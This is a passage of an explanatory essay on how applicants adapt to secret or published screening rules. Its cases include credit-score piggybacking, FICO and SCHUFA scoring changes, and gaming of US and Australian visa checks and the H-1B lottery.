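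This is evidence against disclosure, but the rule reached officials involved in the process, and secret rules often leak through such officials too. Families could also change the facts the rule relied on, at least for long enough to be counted. A rule based on hard evidence, such as land registry entries, would have given the same officials less room for manipulation. The choice of evidence may matter more than the choice between secrecy and disclosure.

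### Why the results disagree

Secrecy made the screen less accurate in the Prosper simulation but more accurate in Kenya, mainly because the researchers in the two studies designed their rules for different applicant behavior. The earlier example, with scores spread from 0 to 100 and qualified people above 50, shows what happens to each kind of rule. Errors are shares of all applicants.

| What applicants do | Bar at 50 | Bar at 60 |
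|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they have no idea of the rule | No errors | 10% wrongly refused |
| Guess the bar two points too low | No errors | 10% wrongly refused |
| Guess the bar two points too high | 8% wrongly admitted | 2% wrongly refused |
| Know the rule | 10% wrongly admitted | No errors |

A bar at 50, like the standard Kenyan rules, is right for people who behave naturally, so every leak makes it worse. A bar at 60 works only if qualified people know they have to raise their scores to reach it. The Prosper rule was like this, so hiding it made the results worse. The more robust Kenyan rules avoided much of the trouble by relying less on things people could easily change, so honest participants did not have to do anything special to get the right result.

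The effect of secrecy also depends on what applicants already know. The Kenyan participants knew almost nothing about the rule at the start, and secrecy kept it that way. Where advisers and former insiders have been at work for years, some applicants know the rule because they paid for advice or have the right friends, so not publishing it no longer keeps it secret from everyone. The applicants who know it aren't necessarily the better ones.

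A screener can also raise its bar without meaning to. If an access program's reviewers mostly see polished applications, they may start to treat polish as normal. An honest engineer who doesn't know this and writes two plain sentences about her work may be rejected, like a qualified person who scores 55 without knowing the bar is 60.

### Changing the secret rule

Screeners often combine secrecy with regular changes, so that whatever applicants learn goes out of date. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 people and a rule based on three habits, one of which was both the most informative and the easiest to change. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it, and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to 1.9, but it rose to about 1,500 when people responded again. The next version went back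 to relying on the easily changed habit. After 1,000 rounds the rule was still swinging back and forth, while a rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to make gaming matter a great deal. In a milder simulation based on their Kenyan data, the retrained rule nearly matched the one that allowed for gaming after about four rounds, then got worse again.

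Shao and colleagues analyse the same practice from the applicants' side. In their model, the screener changes its rule as it learns from its mistakes, and some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. The weight on each older rule shrinks by a factor γ, so a γ near 1 means long memories. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes the screener makes while learning. Depending on the circumstances, the multiplier is either 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or the largest number of different profiles that applicants could make look like the same profile.

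The second multiplier comes from information the screener loses. Applicants who know the rule and cannot meet it have no reason to alter anything, so if the screener later learns that it was wrong to refuse one, it knows which profile it misjudged. Applicants working from old rules may change something and still be refused, and the screener then cannot tell what their original profile was. These are worst-case results, and real screeners may do much better. But the screener in the model finds out after every decision whether it was right, and an access program seldom finds out about the people it refused.

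### Telling applicants some of the rule

Uncertainty might deter gaming even when applicants have a fair idea of the rule. In an example from Björkegren and colleagues, a borrower might believe that each extra call they make adds $2 to the loan, or that it adds either $4 or nothing with equal chances. The average gain is the same, so a borrower who doesn't mind risk will game just as much in both cases, but a cautious one will game less in the second.

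The argument is weaker for an access program. Its decision is a yes or a no, so applicants have less reason to be cautious about the size of the reward and mainly consider whether the chance of success justifies the effort. A firm applying under its own name may also worry that a refusal will count against it later, while an attacker who can reapply under another name loses only time. Uncertainty could therefore deter the firm more than the attacker.

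A screener can also reveal part of its rule. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give the example of a technology company that tells candidates their interview will cover lists and binary trees, two standard ways of organizing data, but not which questions it will ask. In their model, applicants start with the same beliefs about which rules are likely. The screener truthfully names a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and each applicant then decides what to change by weighing the chance of approval against the effort and expense. The screener picks the set that leads to the fewest mistakes.

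Suppose approval is worth 1 and depends on one of four documents, but applicants don't know which. Each document costs a legitimate applicant 0.3 to produce and an impostor 0.6. If the screener reveals nothing, each document has a one in four chance of being the right one. That chance is worth only 0.25, so nobody produces any. If the screener names the document, everybody produces it, including the impostors. But if it narrows the choice to two documents, legitimate applicants will produce both, spending 0.6 to be sure of getting 1. An impostor would have to spend 1.2 to do the same, so only the legitimate applicants get in.

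The example works because the documents are easier for legitimate applicants to get, which is the single-crossing condition again. Cohen and colleagues also assume that all applicants share the same beliefs about the rules, but someone who has bought advice may already know which of the two documents counts. They prove that finding the best set of rules to reveal is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem gets easier if applicants start out thinking all the possible rules are equally likely.

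Publishing results instead of rules changes who applies. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, model a firm that screens job candidates and then puts those who pass through a costly trial. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. If the trial costs a candidate 40% of what the job is worth, people in a group with a published rate of 45% will apply, and those in a group with a rate of 35% will not. The published rates help candidates avoid wasted effort, but under mild conditions they also let the firm decide which groups apply by adjusting how its screen treats them.

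The candidates in that model don't know whether they are qualified, so they can learn something about themselves from a published rate. An honest engineer unsure whether an access program is meant for people like her could use such figures in the same way. An impostor already knows the program isn't meant for him, and would use them only to choose which kind of applicant to imitate.

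## Can a credit score be raised without becoming a safer borrower?

The FICO score is the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States. Scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means the borrower is less likely to fall behind on payments. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, calculates the scores from the records that three credit bureaus keep on each person's debts. The company keeps the formula secret but discloses the broad factors. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) lists these as payment history, outstanding debt, length of credit history, mix of credit and applications for new credit. Payment history makes up 35% of the score and length of history 15%.

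Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) point out in *Credit Scoring and Loan Default* that a credit score ranks borrowers by risk but doesn't give their probability of default. A borrower with a score of 700 should be less likely to default than one with 650 in the same year, but both are more likely to default in a recession. The score also draws only on the credit file, so a borrower's expecting to lose her job next month doesn't change it.

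Most of the records behind a credit score are hard evidence, because banks, not borrowers, report them. They are difficult to forge, but for a while borrowers could easily rent someone else's.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

American cardholders can add an authorized user, who may spend on the account without being liable for the debt. Card issuers usually report the account's whole history on the authorized user's credit record, even if that person joined recently. A student whose mother adds her to a 20-year-old card can have 20 years of on-time payments on her record almost at once.

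The arrangement stems in large part from a rule against discrimination. In the 1970s women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. Since 1975 the federal Regulation B has required lenders to report such accounts for both spouses and consider them when either one applies. But lenders generally didn't record which authorized users were spouses, so credit score designers couldn't distinguish spouses from strangers, and FICO traditionally gave all authorized-user accounts full weight.

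In 2007 companies began to sell places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice called piggybacking. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a paper by three Federal Reserve economists, describes the market. A customer paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and the account holder could earn about $200 a month. The customer got neither a card nor the account number, so the account holder's main risk was that the customer might obtain a card directly from the bank. The companies looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with credit limits above $50,000.

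Paying to be added to someone else's credit account involves no forgery. The account exists, the payments were on time, and the bank will confirm both, but the record reflects the other person's habits. The fee is also the same for careful and reckless borrowers, so by the logic of Spence's hiring model, paying it cannot distinguish them.

To estimate how much a rented account could raise a score, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records. The account dated from March 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial scoring models. It predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on an account in the next 18 months. Its scores run from 0 to 100 and show where the person ranks in the population. One point equals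 roughly five FICO points, and the last column below uses that conversion.

| Accounts the person already had | Average gain, 0–100 scale | Rough gain in FICO points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 19.4 | 97 |
| 3 to 5 | 9.6 | 48 |
| 6 to 10 | 6.0 | 30 |
| More than 10 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Everyone | 6.9 | 35 |

More than a quarter of the subprime borrowers, those in the riskiest band, moved up a band. The share was 46.8% among those with two accounts or fewer, but only 7.9% among those with two or more recent late payments, because one clean account does little to offset a bad record. About 1% of people lost points, mostly because the extra account moved them from the model's separate formula for people with few accounts to a harsher one.

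Avery and colleagues deliberately chose a very good account, so these gains are close to an upper bound. They could not determine how many people were piggybacking, because a rented account looks like any other on a credit record.

FICO's own simulations support this. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against a business that charged people to improve their credit records. FICO supplied testimony based on simulations in which adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring records rarely raised their scores into the 700s within a short time. So piggybacking was a poor purchase for many of the people most likely to buy it, and worked best for those with hardly any credit record.

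### What FICO did about it

Lenders complained, and in 2007 Fair Isaac announced that FICO 08, the next version of its credit score, would ignore authorized-user accounts. A former Fair Isaac manager blamed the card issuers' negligence, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*. That criticism has some merit, since an issuer could ask how a new user is related to the account holder.

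Ignoring authorized-user accounts would have affected far more people than the cheats, since over a third of the people in the Federal Reserve's data had at least one. The accounts also made predictions slightly more accurate. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, its ability to separate good borrowers from bad fell from 57.1 to 57.0 on a standard 0-to-100 measure. For people with two accounts or fewer, it fell from 42.7 to 40.2. An authorized user is often a spouse or child who can rely on the account holder for money, which probably makes the user a safer borrower too.

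The accounts were therefore most useful to lenders for the people who could gain most by renting one. Fair Isaac dropped its plan in 2008. In FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the company said its scientists had found a way to count the accounts while greatly reducing the effect of tampering. According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, being on a better payer's account could add as much as 400 points under older versions, and the effect would be much smaller under FICO 08. A 400-point gain must be a rare extreme, given the averages in the simulation. The company had reduced the weight of the accounts, as Frankel and Kartik would later recommend for manipulable evidence.

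### When lenders stopped looking past the score

Lenders also adapt to credit scores. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American mortgage lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitization. The share of new subprime mortgages that were securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower. In effect, lenders had become applicants screened by investors, and the score was one of the main signals.

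Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders responded by no longer collecting information that investors couldn't check. This soft information, as economists call it, includes signs that a borrower's job is at risk or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Collecting it takes a loan officer's time, and a lender that sells the loan gets nothing in return. Rajan and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2015 article, that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported measures even if the unreported ones were bad.

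This can make a forecast of defaults too low, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a mortgage, and 20 of them have shaky jobs, which an interview would reveal. A lender that keeps its loans interviews the applicants and refuses those 20. Eight of the other 80 default, a rate of 10%. A lender that sells its loans skips the interviews and accepts everyone. If half of the 20 also default, the total is 18 defaults in 100 loans. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will still forecast 10% for a score of 600, although no borrower has done anything to change their score.

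Rajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates for people with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where an interview would have been most useful. The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults from 2001 on, and the shortfall grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, and smaller where the lender had documents proving the borrower's income and assets.

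Falling house prices explain part of this, but about half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for them. Their case is stronger because the model was already failing on loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising.

Other economists doubt that the score itself got worse. Bhardwaj and Sengupta studied more than seven million subprime mortgages and compared how often borrowers in adjacent score bands kept up their payments. For loans made in 2000, borrowers scoring 580 to 619 were 4.45 percentage points more likely to go two years without a serious delinquency than those scoring 540 to 579. For loans made in 2006, the gap was only 1.68 points. But the higher scorers had also been getting riskier loans, because lenders let a good score make up for a small deposit or missing paperwork. After adjusting for that, Bhardwaj and Sengupta found that the score ranked borrowers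 about as well as before. They also found no sign of widespread score manipulation, though smaller-scale cheating wouldn't show up in their data.

These findings are compatible because a score can still rank people correctly while lenders misuse it, either by ignoring what it leaves out or by treating it as a reason to take other risks. But securitization can't be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) found in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* that default models also did badly on mortgages made after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. They attribute this to changes in the economy that break the link between what a lender knows when making the loan and what later happens to the borrower. Fitting the models to a mixture of good and bad years helped traditional models but did little for the machine-learning model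 they tried.

### Showing borrowers their scores

The evidence so far concerns scores becoming less accurate measures of risk. But a borrower who learns that her score is poor may start paying her bills on time. Homonoff and colleagues tested this with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student-loan company that began offering free FICO scores on its website in June 2015. They randomly assigned about 90% of the customers to receive quarterly emails with a link to the score and the other 10% to receive none. Customers had to log in to see the score, which came with two reasons for it, such as a missed payment or a short credit history.

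Fewer than half of the people sent emails opened any in the first year, and the emails made people only about eight percentage points more likely to look at their scores. Even so, the emailed group was 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a payment at least 30 days late at the end of that year, compared with a rate of 17.5% in the group without emails. The emailed group's average FICO score was also about two-thirds of a point higher.

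Those averages include people who ignored the emails. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that for people who looked at their scores because of an email, the chance of a late payment fell by nine percentage points, to about half the usual rate, and the score rose by 8.2 points. This estimate assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to look. An email from a lender may also remind people to pay, although changing the wording made no difference to the results. Three emails worked as well as a continuing series.

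Most of the improvement came from people who started with scores between 600 and 638, whose rate of late payment fell by 3.2 points. People with lower scores changed less, perhaps because many were already at least three months behind and couldn't catch up. The effect on late payments had faded by the end of the second year, but the gain in scores mostly lasted.

In a follow-up survey, which fewer than 1% of customers completed, people in the emailed group were less likely to overestimate their scores but no better than the others at naming ways to improve their credit. They seem to have learned what their scores were, but not how the formula worked. This experiment is therefore evidence for telling people their results, but only weak evidence for publishing the rule.

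### The cheapest way to gain points

Whether adaptation harms a lender depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also lowers the risk. Someone with several recent late payments gains little from a rented account, so the obvious way to raise their score is to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. Someone with almost no credit history can do little to build an honest record faster. Among Sallie Mae's customers, an extra year of history was associated with a score only 1.1 points higher. Under the older FICO versions, a rented account might have added close to 100 points for such a person without making repayment any more likely.

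The cheapest way to raise a score also depends on what the score is for. Homonoff and colleagues cite research on people scoring between 600 and 700, in which a score ten points higher went with an interest rate about a third of a percentage point lower on new credit cards. If that held for a gain of 35 points, it would save about $58 a year on a $5,000 balance, which would not justify a $1,000 rental fee. On a $200,000 mortgage, a rate just half a percentage point lower saves about $1,000 in the first year. Renting could also be worth the fee for someone just below a cutoff, and 620 is a common one. A score that is safe enough from manipulation for credit cards may therefore not be safe enough for mortgages, even though the formula is the same.

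The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that helped to create piggybacking, let lenders keep their formulas secret. But a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't just reply that the score was too low. It doesn't have to explain how it weighed those reasons or what score would have been enough.

Applicants who are given reasons for a denial learn what to change but not by how much, which is a sensible compromise if the change is a good one. A borrower told "Late payments on your accounts" may start paying on time. If the reason is "Your credit history is too short", she may wait, or look for an old account to join. Both reasons are honest, and withholding the second would be unfair to people who could respond legitimately, such as by asking a parent to add them to an account. Lenders should instead rely less on things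 that applicants can buy, such as a place on a stranger's old account. Requiring reasons may help lenders notice these things, since they have to put into words what they are rewarding.

### Germany publishes its criteria

In 2022 SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, named the factors behind its score but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent manipulation, according to Basic Thinking's *Score Simulator so will die Schufa ihr Image aufpolieren* (2022). The score it showed consumers also differed from the one it gave businesses. The EU's highest court later ruled that a SCHUFA score counts as an automated decision when a contract depends heavily on it. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, explains that this gives people a right to know how their score came about.

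SCHUFA introduced a new score in March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points, according to the German personal-finance publisher Biallo (2026). The old method used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* Consumers can see the new criteria and calculate their score themselves, according to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), so nobody needs to reconstruct the formula any more, as the OpenSCHUFA volunteers tried to do. Consumers and businesses are also meant to see the same score.

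The first reactions were complaints, so publishing the formula evidently didn't persuade everyone that it was fair. In June 2026 the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), described people whose ratings had dropped from very good to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One person in Bavaria called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

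The complaints also don't show whether the new score is better or worse. Some of these people may have been rated too favourably before, and others may have lost points because SCHUFA dropped details that counted in their favour. People whose ratings improved had less reason to write to a consumer organisation.

It is also too early to know whether Germans are gaming the new score, which is less than a year old. Some ways to gain points should make lenders safer, since SCHUFA deducts points for missed payments and for loans that a bank has cancelled. The old score also counted a person's bank accounts, credit cards and mobile-phone contracts, and people can change those numbers in an afternoon. It will be useful to compare default rates between people who raised their scores after March 2026 and people who had the same scores all along. If the first group defaults more often, some of them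 will have learned the formula without becoming safer borrowers.

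## What do visa applicants learn to show, and who benefits?

Applicants for the F-1, the main American student visa, must convince a consular officer in a short interview that they will go home after their studies. Section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act requires officers to presume that applicants intend to immigrate until they show otherwise. Officers cannot check an intention the way a lender checks past payments, so they look for reasons the applicant might leave, such as a family or a job at home, and judge whether the study plan makes sense.

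Officers refused 35% of F-1 applications in fiscal year 2025, up from 31% the year before and 23% in 2015, according to AcademicJobs' *The Rising Tide of Student Visa Refusals*. The rate for African applicants was 64%, according to a Shorelight analysis cited in The College Fix's *Trump admin rejects 35% of student visa requests*. Shorelight recruits international students for American universities, so it has an interest in higher approval rates. Still, its complaint in *Beyond the Interview* (2026) about refusals that "felt inconsistent and unexplained" is easy to believe because officers explain so little.

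Applicants compare notes on forums, and agents collect their clients' accounts of what the officer asked. These accounts are weaker evidence of what works than they seem. If officers refuse 35% of applicants, about 65 out of 100 people who follow a useless tip will still get a visa, and many of them will recommend the tip. Likewise, an agent whose coaching does nothing can truthfully advertise a success rate of about 65%.

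Forum posts also record what applicants said, but the officer may have decided on other grounds. Visitor visas use the same test of intent, and the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* for fiscal year 2025 was 2% for citizens of the United Arab Emirates and 58% for Ugandans. The two groups differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't prove that officers judge people by nationality, but better interview answers seem very unlikely to close it.

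Applicants for some other visas can find out more about how officers judge evidence. The Administrative Appeals Office, which reviews refusals of work-based petitions, publishes its reasoning. *Immigration News 2026* (2026), an article by a New York law practice, recommends studying these decisions to see how officers weigh evidence, and immigration lawyers do so. Lawyers can learn from the refusals which kinds of evidence failed and why, while students who read forum posts mostly learn what other students believe.

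### Australia drops the essay

Student applicants learn not to admit that they might like to stay. Until 2024 Australia had a similar test, the Genuine Temporary Entrant requirement. Applicants wrote a statement of around 300 words on why they wanted to study in Australia and on their ties to home through relationships, work and money, according to Insider Guides' *An Update to the Genuine Temporary Entry Requirement for Prospective International Students*.

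Such a statement probably revealed little about whether an applicant planned to stay. Applicants knew the right answer, and those who secretly planned to stay could write it as easily as those who didn't. The test was hardest on candid people, because Australia offers some graduates a legal route to permanent residence, and a student who mentioned hoping to use it weakened her own application. Language models have since made it almost effortless to write a fluent 300 words, as they did for proposals on Freelancer.com.

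The Genuine Student requirement replaced the old test on 23 March 2024. According to Academies Australasia's *New Genuine Student Requirement*, the government said it wanted to clarify how officers assess an intention to study and end confusion about whether students may say they want to migrate. Students may say so, and they no longer have to show that they intend to stay only temporarily. Study NT's *Changes to student visas* (2024) explains that, instead of writing a statement, they answer set questions about their circumstances at home, why they chose the course and the college, and what they understand the course to involve. Study Australia's *The new Genuine Student requirement* (2024) says the answers give "context to the documentary evidence".

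An agent or a chatbot can answer set questions too, so the new format probably does little to stop coaching. The two other changes seem more useful. Officers can compare a specific answer about a job or a previous course with the documents, which they could seldom do with a general essay. The government has also stopped asking a question that gave applicants a reason to lie. A higher refusal rate might come from better detection or from more mistakes, so refusal rates cannot show whether the new test works better. Comparing how many students admitted under each test enrolled and kept attending would be more informative.

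Applicants for American student visas still have to say that they will leave, although many who study in the United States later work there. Among the workers selected in the 2026 lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs, 71.5% held an American advanced degree, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. Many of them presumably entered on student visas. They may have changed their minds, which is legal, but it makes what applicants say before their studies begin a poor guide to what they will do.

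### Buying extraordinary ability

The EB-1A visa gives permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability", judged by their achievements rather than their intentions. Applicants must first meet at least three of ten published criteria, such as winning awards, writing scholarly articles or belonging to a professional association. Officers then decide whether the evidence as a whole puts the applicant at the top of their field.

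CBS News' *Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry* found sellers offering evidence for several of those criteria. One told a software engineer who was pretending to be interested that $500 would make him fourth author of a nearly finished computer science paper. The seller later denied this and called the $500 a conference fee. A broker in Nigeria charged $500 for a citation, which he provided by writing a new article that cited the client's old one. At least seven successful applicants from one coaching program, Next League Program in Arizona, held the same business award, which immigration lawyers described as easy to get for a fee.

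Most of this evidence would pass a simple check, because the journal did publish the article and the awarding body did give the prize. It counts as hard evidence, but the people who would confirm it have been paid. A rented credit history at least recorded real payments. Third-party evidence is reliable only to the extent that the third party has reason to refuse some applicants.

Demand for EB-1 green cards comes partly from longer waits in other categories. Congress limits employment-based green cards to about 140,000 a year, with no more than 7% for citizens of any one country, so skilled Indians and Chinese can wait for years. The wait for EB-1 is shorter than for EB-2, the next category down, which requires less acclaim. An engineer who would qualify for EB-2 can save years by looking a little more distinguished. CBS News counted about 2,500 EB-1A petitions in official data for the last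 three months of 2021 and nearly 7,500 for April to June 2025.

Meanwhile officers became harder to convince. Raju Law, an immigration practice, reports that the approval rate fell from about 67% in that 2025 quarter to around 53% later that year, and that requests for more evidence rose from roughly 35% of petitions in 2022 and 2023 to nearly half by early 2025. The approval rate fell again in the last three months of 2025, according to Beyond Border's *USCIS Releases Q1 FY2026 Case Processing Data* (2026). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these petitions, can revoke a visa obtained with false evidence, and people it catches may be unable to get another. In December 2025 it announced a special vetting unit, according to ILRC, an immigrant-rights legal centre. Two months later, Congress's audit office was still urging USCIS in testimony to carry out its own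 earlier recommendations on fraud risk (Gambler, *Implementing GAO's Recommendations Would Help Manage Fraud Risks in Immigration Benefit Programs*, 2026).

A falling approval rate could mean that officers are catching more bought evidence, that weaker candidates are applying, or that officers now distrust the kinds of evidence brokers sell. That distrust would hurt honest applicants. Lawyers at The Insightful Immigration Blog describe many petitions with the same memberships, the same categories of award and similar invitations to judge competitions. A researcher who earned those credentials before brokers sold them now has a file that looks like the others. Melissa Warburton, a lawyer who left USCIS in 2025, says the vast majority of EB-1A applicants are not fraudulent, so much of the extra suspicion must fall on people who did nothing wrong.

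### A lottery with more than one ticket

Applicants can improve their odds even in a lottery, where there is no officer to impress. The H-1B program limits new visas to 85,000 a year, and since 2020 USCIS has chosen among employers' electronic registrations by lottery. Until 2024 it drew registrations instead of people. An employer could enter each worker only once, but a worker entered by several employers had a better chance of being selected. Each entry used to cost $10, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

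The table uses the official counts in USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026). The draw for each fiscal year takes place the previous March.

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Of these, for workers entered more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
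| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the 2024 draw USCIS selected 188,400 registrations, about one in four. A worker entered by five companies therefore had about a 76% chance of selection, for $50 in fees, while a worker with a single entry had a 25% chance, down from 46% three years earlier. Part of that drop was because more people applied, but the extra entries made it worse.

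Some workers with several entries had several real job offers, which was legal. Employers had to attest, under penalty of perjury, that they had not colluded to improve anyone's odds. But the attestation was the employer's own statement about itself, and an employer without a real vacancy could sign it as easily as one with a vacancy. USCIS later investigated the 2023 and 2024 seasons, denied and revoked petitions, and referred cases for prosecution.

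The Department of Homeland Security, USCIS's parent department, changed the lottery in *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) so that each worker is entered once, however many employers register them. If the worker is selected, every one of those employers may file a petition. Each registration must include the number of the worker's passport or travel document, and nobody may be registered under more than one document. The rule still allows several employers to register the same worker, but doing so no longer improves the worker's odds.

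Registrations for workers entered more than once fell by 88% in the first year. The fee had not yet changed, so it can't explain the drop. The investigations may have deterred some companies, and USCIS credits both them and the rule change. But the number of workers with only one registration rose by about 73,000 at the same time, as you would expect if many workers who used to get several entries now got one. The fee rose to $215 for the 2026 draw, which probably contributed to the second fall. A worker's chance of selection in that draw was about 35%.

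USCIS now relies on the passport as it once relied on the employer's promise. Some people who commented on a later rule alleged that staffing companies were altering passport numbers to enter workers repeatedly, and asked USCIS to require a passport scan with every registration. DHS declined because an employer whose worker wins must submit evidence of the passport, and USCIS may deny the petition if the details don't match. Checking only the winners means reviewing about 120,000 files instead of 344,000, and a false entry gains nothing unless it wins.

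### Weighting the draw by pay

The fair lottery lasted two seasons. In *DHS Changes Process for Awarding H-1B Work Visas*, a USCIS spokesman said employers had exploited random selection to bring in workers for less than they would pay Americans. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) now gives each worker one to four entries, depending on how their pay compares with others' in the same occupation and area. The lowest pay level starts at about the 17th percentile of local pay and the highest at about the 67th.

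A salary can be a good signal by Spence's standard, because paying $30,000 more is worthwhile for an employer who needs the worker and a waste for one who doesn't. DHS makes the same argument when it predicts that businesses won't raise pay beyond what a worker's skills justify. But the wage level depends on the job's official occupation code as well as the salary. Commenters warned that the biggest new temptation would be to classify a job under an occupation that usually pays less, so that the same salary counts as a higher level and earns more entries at no extra cost to the employer.

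Other commenters expected employers to report inflated wages and have workers quietly return the difference, or to offer part-time jobs at a high hourly rate. One proposed fixing the problem with occupation codes by judging every salary against the best-paid occupation in its family. DHS rejected this as confusing and relied on checks after selection. The petition must match the registration, the employer must pay the promised wage, officers make unannounced visits, and USCIS can deny a later petition that tries to lower the pay.

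The first weighted draw took place in March 2026. Registrations fell by 38.5%, to 211,600, and 17.7% of those selected were at the lowest wage level, according to Fragomen. The weighting probably discouraged some employers of junior staff, but employers also faced a $100,000 fee for workers hired from abroad, as Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) notes. By October, a court case had temporarily blocked the fee, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). To find out whether employers are reclassifying jobs, USCIS could look for salaries that stayed the same while the occupation code changed.

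### Deleting posts and giving up

Applicants also adapt to checks whose purpose they can only guess at. American consulates began reviewing the online presence of all student and exchange applicants on 18 June 2025 and added H-1B workers and their families on 15 December, according to Stanford's Bechtel International Center's *Social Media Vetting in U.S. Visa Applications*. Officers may ask for every username an applicant has used in the past five years. The government did not say what would count against an applicant, and companies that delete posts in bulk saw more business, according to QOSHE's *International students look to cleanse social media amid new Trump visa policy* (2025).

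Caixin's *US Visa Scrutiny Pushes Chinese Students to Scrub Their Social Media* (2025) reports that Li Yingjie, a student in Hong Kong, deleted jokes about exam stress in case an officer misread them. Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, reports that Owolabi, a 23-year-old Nigerian with a place on a cybersecurity master's course in Connecticut, went back through years of posts and removed criticism of American policy. In Singapore Management University's *US social media screening for visas*, Tracy Loh, who teaches communication there, advised applicants to avoid or delete critical posts. She expected officers to scroll at random rather than recover deleted material, but she warned strongly against hiding accounts.

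Anyone can delete a post in seconds, so an officer learns almost nothing from a clean account. Someone planning harm has the strongest reason to clean up early and thoroughly. An honest student who does it in a panic the week before the interview may leave an empty page, which QOSHE's article notes could itself raise alarms. Officers then have less information about everybody, and what remains comes mostly from people who did not hear the advice to delete their posts.

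Other students never reach the interview. The State Department issued 23% fewer F-1 visas in 2025 than in 2024, and 36% fewer between May and August, according to Test Ninjas' *New State Department data* (2026). If the number of applications had stayed the same, a rise in the refusal rate from 31% to 35% would have cut visas by only about 6%, so most of the drop must come from a fall in completed applications. The government stopped scheduling student interviews in May while it prepared the new checks, so some people who wanted to apply could not. Others decided against it, including Chinese science students described in Caixin's *Tighter Visa Scrutiny Drives Chinese STEM Students to Give Up* (2025).

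Students with an offer from another country can most easily drop out of the visa process, and they are often the ones American universities most want. Someone whose purpose requires being in the United States will put up with the wait. If the first group leaves and the second stays, social-media vetting could increase the share of applicants who are the people it is meant to catch.

### Whom the advisers help

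Visa advisers serve both kinds of applicant, often with the same service. A first-time applicant whose family has never travelled may not know that an officer will want to hear about her father's shop. An adviser who tells her this makes her application more accurate. Loren Locke, an immigration lawyer, told CBS News that helping clients find legitimate opportunities to raise their profile "is not wrong" but that the line between that and something shady can be hard to see.

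Clients can be victims too. Two former participants in Next League Program paid about $10,000 each and got mainly recorded videos. They came to believe that others in the program were buying credentials. The company denies selling or requiring any award or publication, and two participants it put forward praised the program. It also reports that 56 people who completed the program received EB-1A visas. That is weak evidence that the program helps without knowing how many applied, because at the mid-2025 approval rate of 67%, 84 typical applicants would receive about 56 approvals. Locke Immigration's *Exposed* describes other consultants who promise guaranteed approval and supply invented awards. If officers notice, the client may lose any chance of a visa, while the consultant keeps the fee.

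Most clients are probably honest, because most applicants are. But advisers can make a screen worse even when they mainly help honest people. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants are honest and, without advice, officers would approve 60% of them and 20% of the 50 dishonest applicants. If 500 of the honest applicants buy advice that raises their approval rate to 70%, and 40 of the dishonest ones buy evidence that raises theirs to 60%, officers approve 50 more honest people and 16 more dishonest ones. The dishonest share of those approved rises from 1.7% to 4%.

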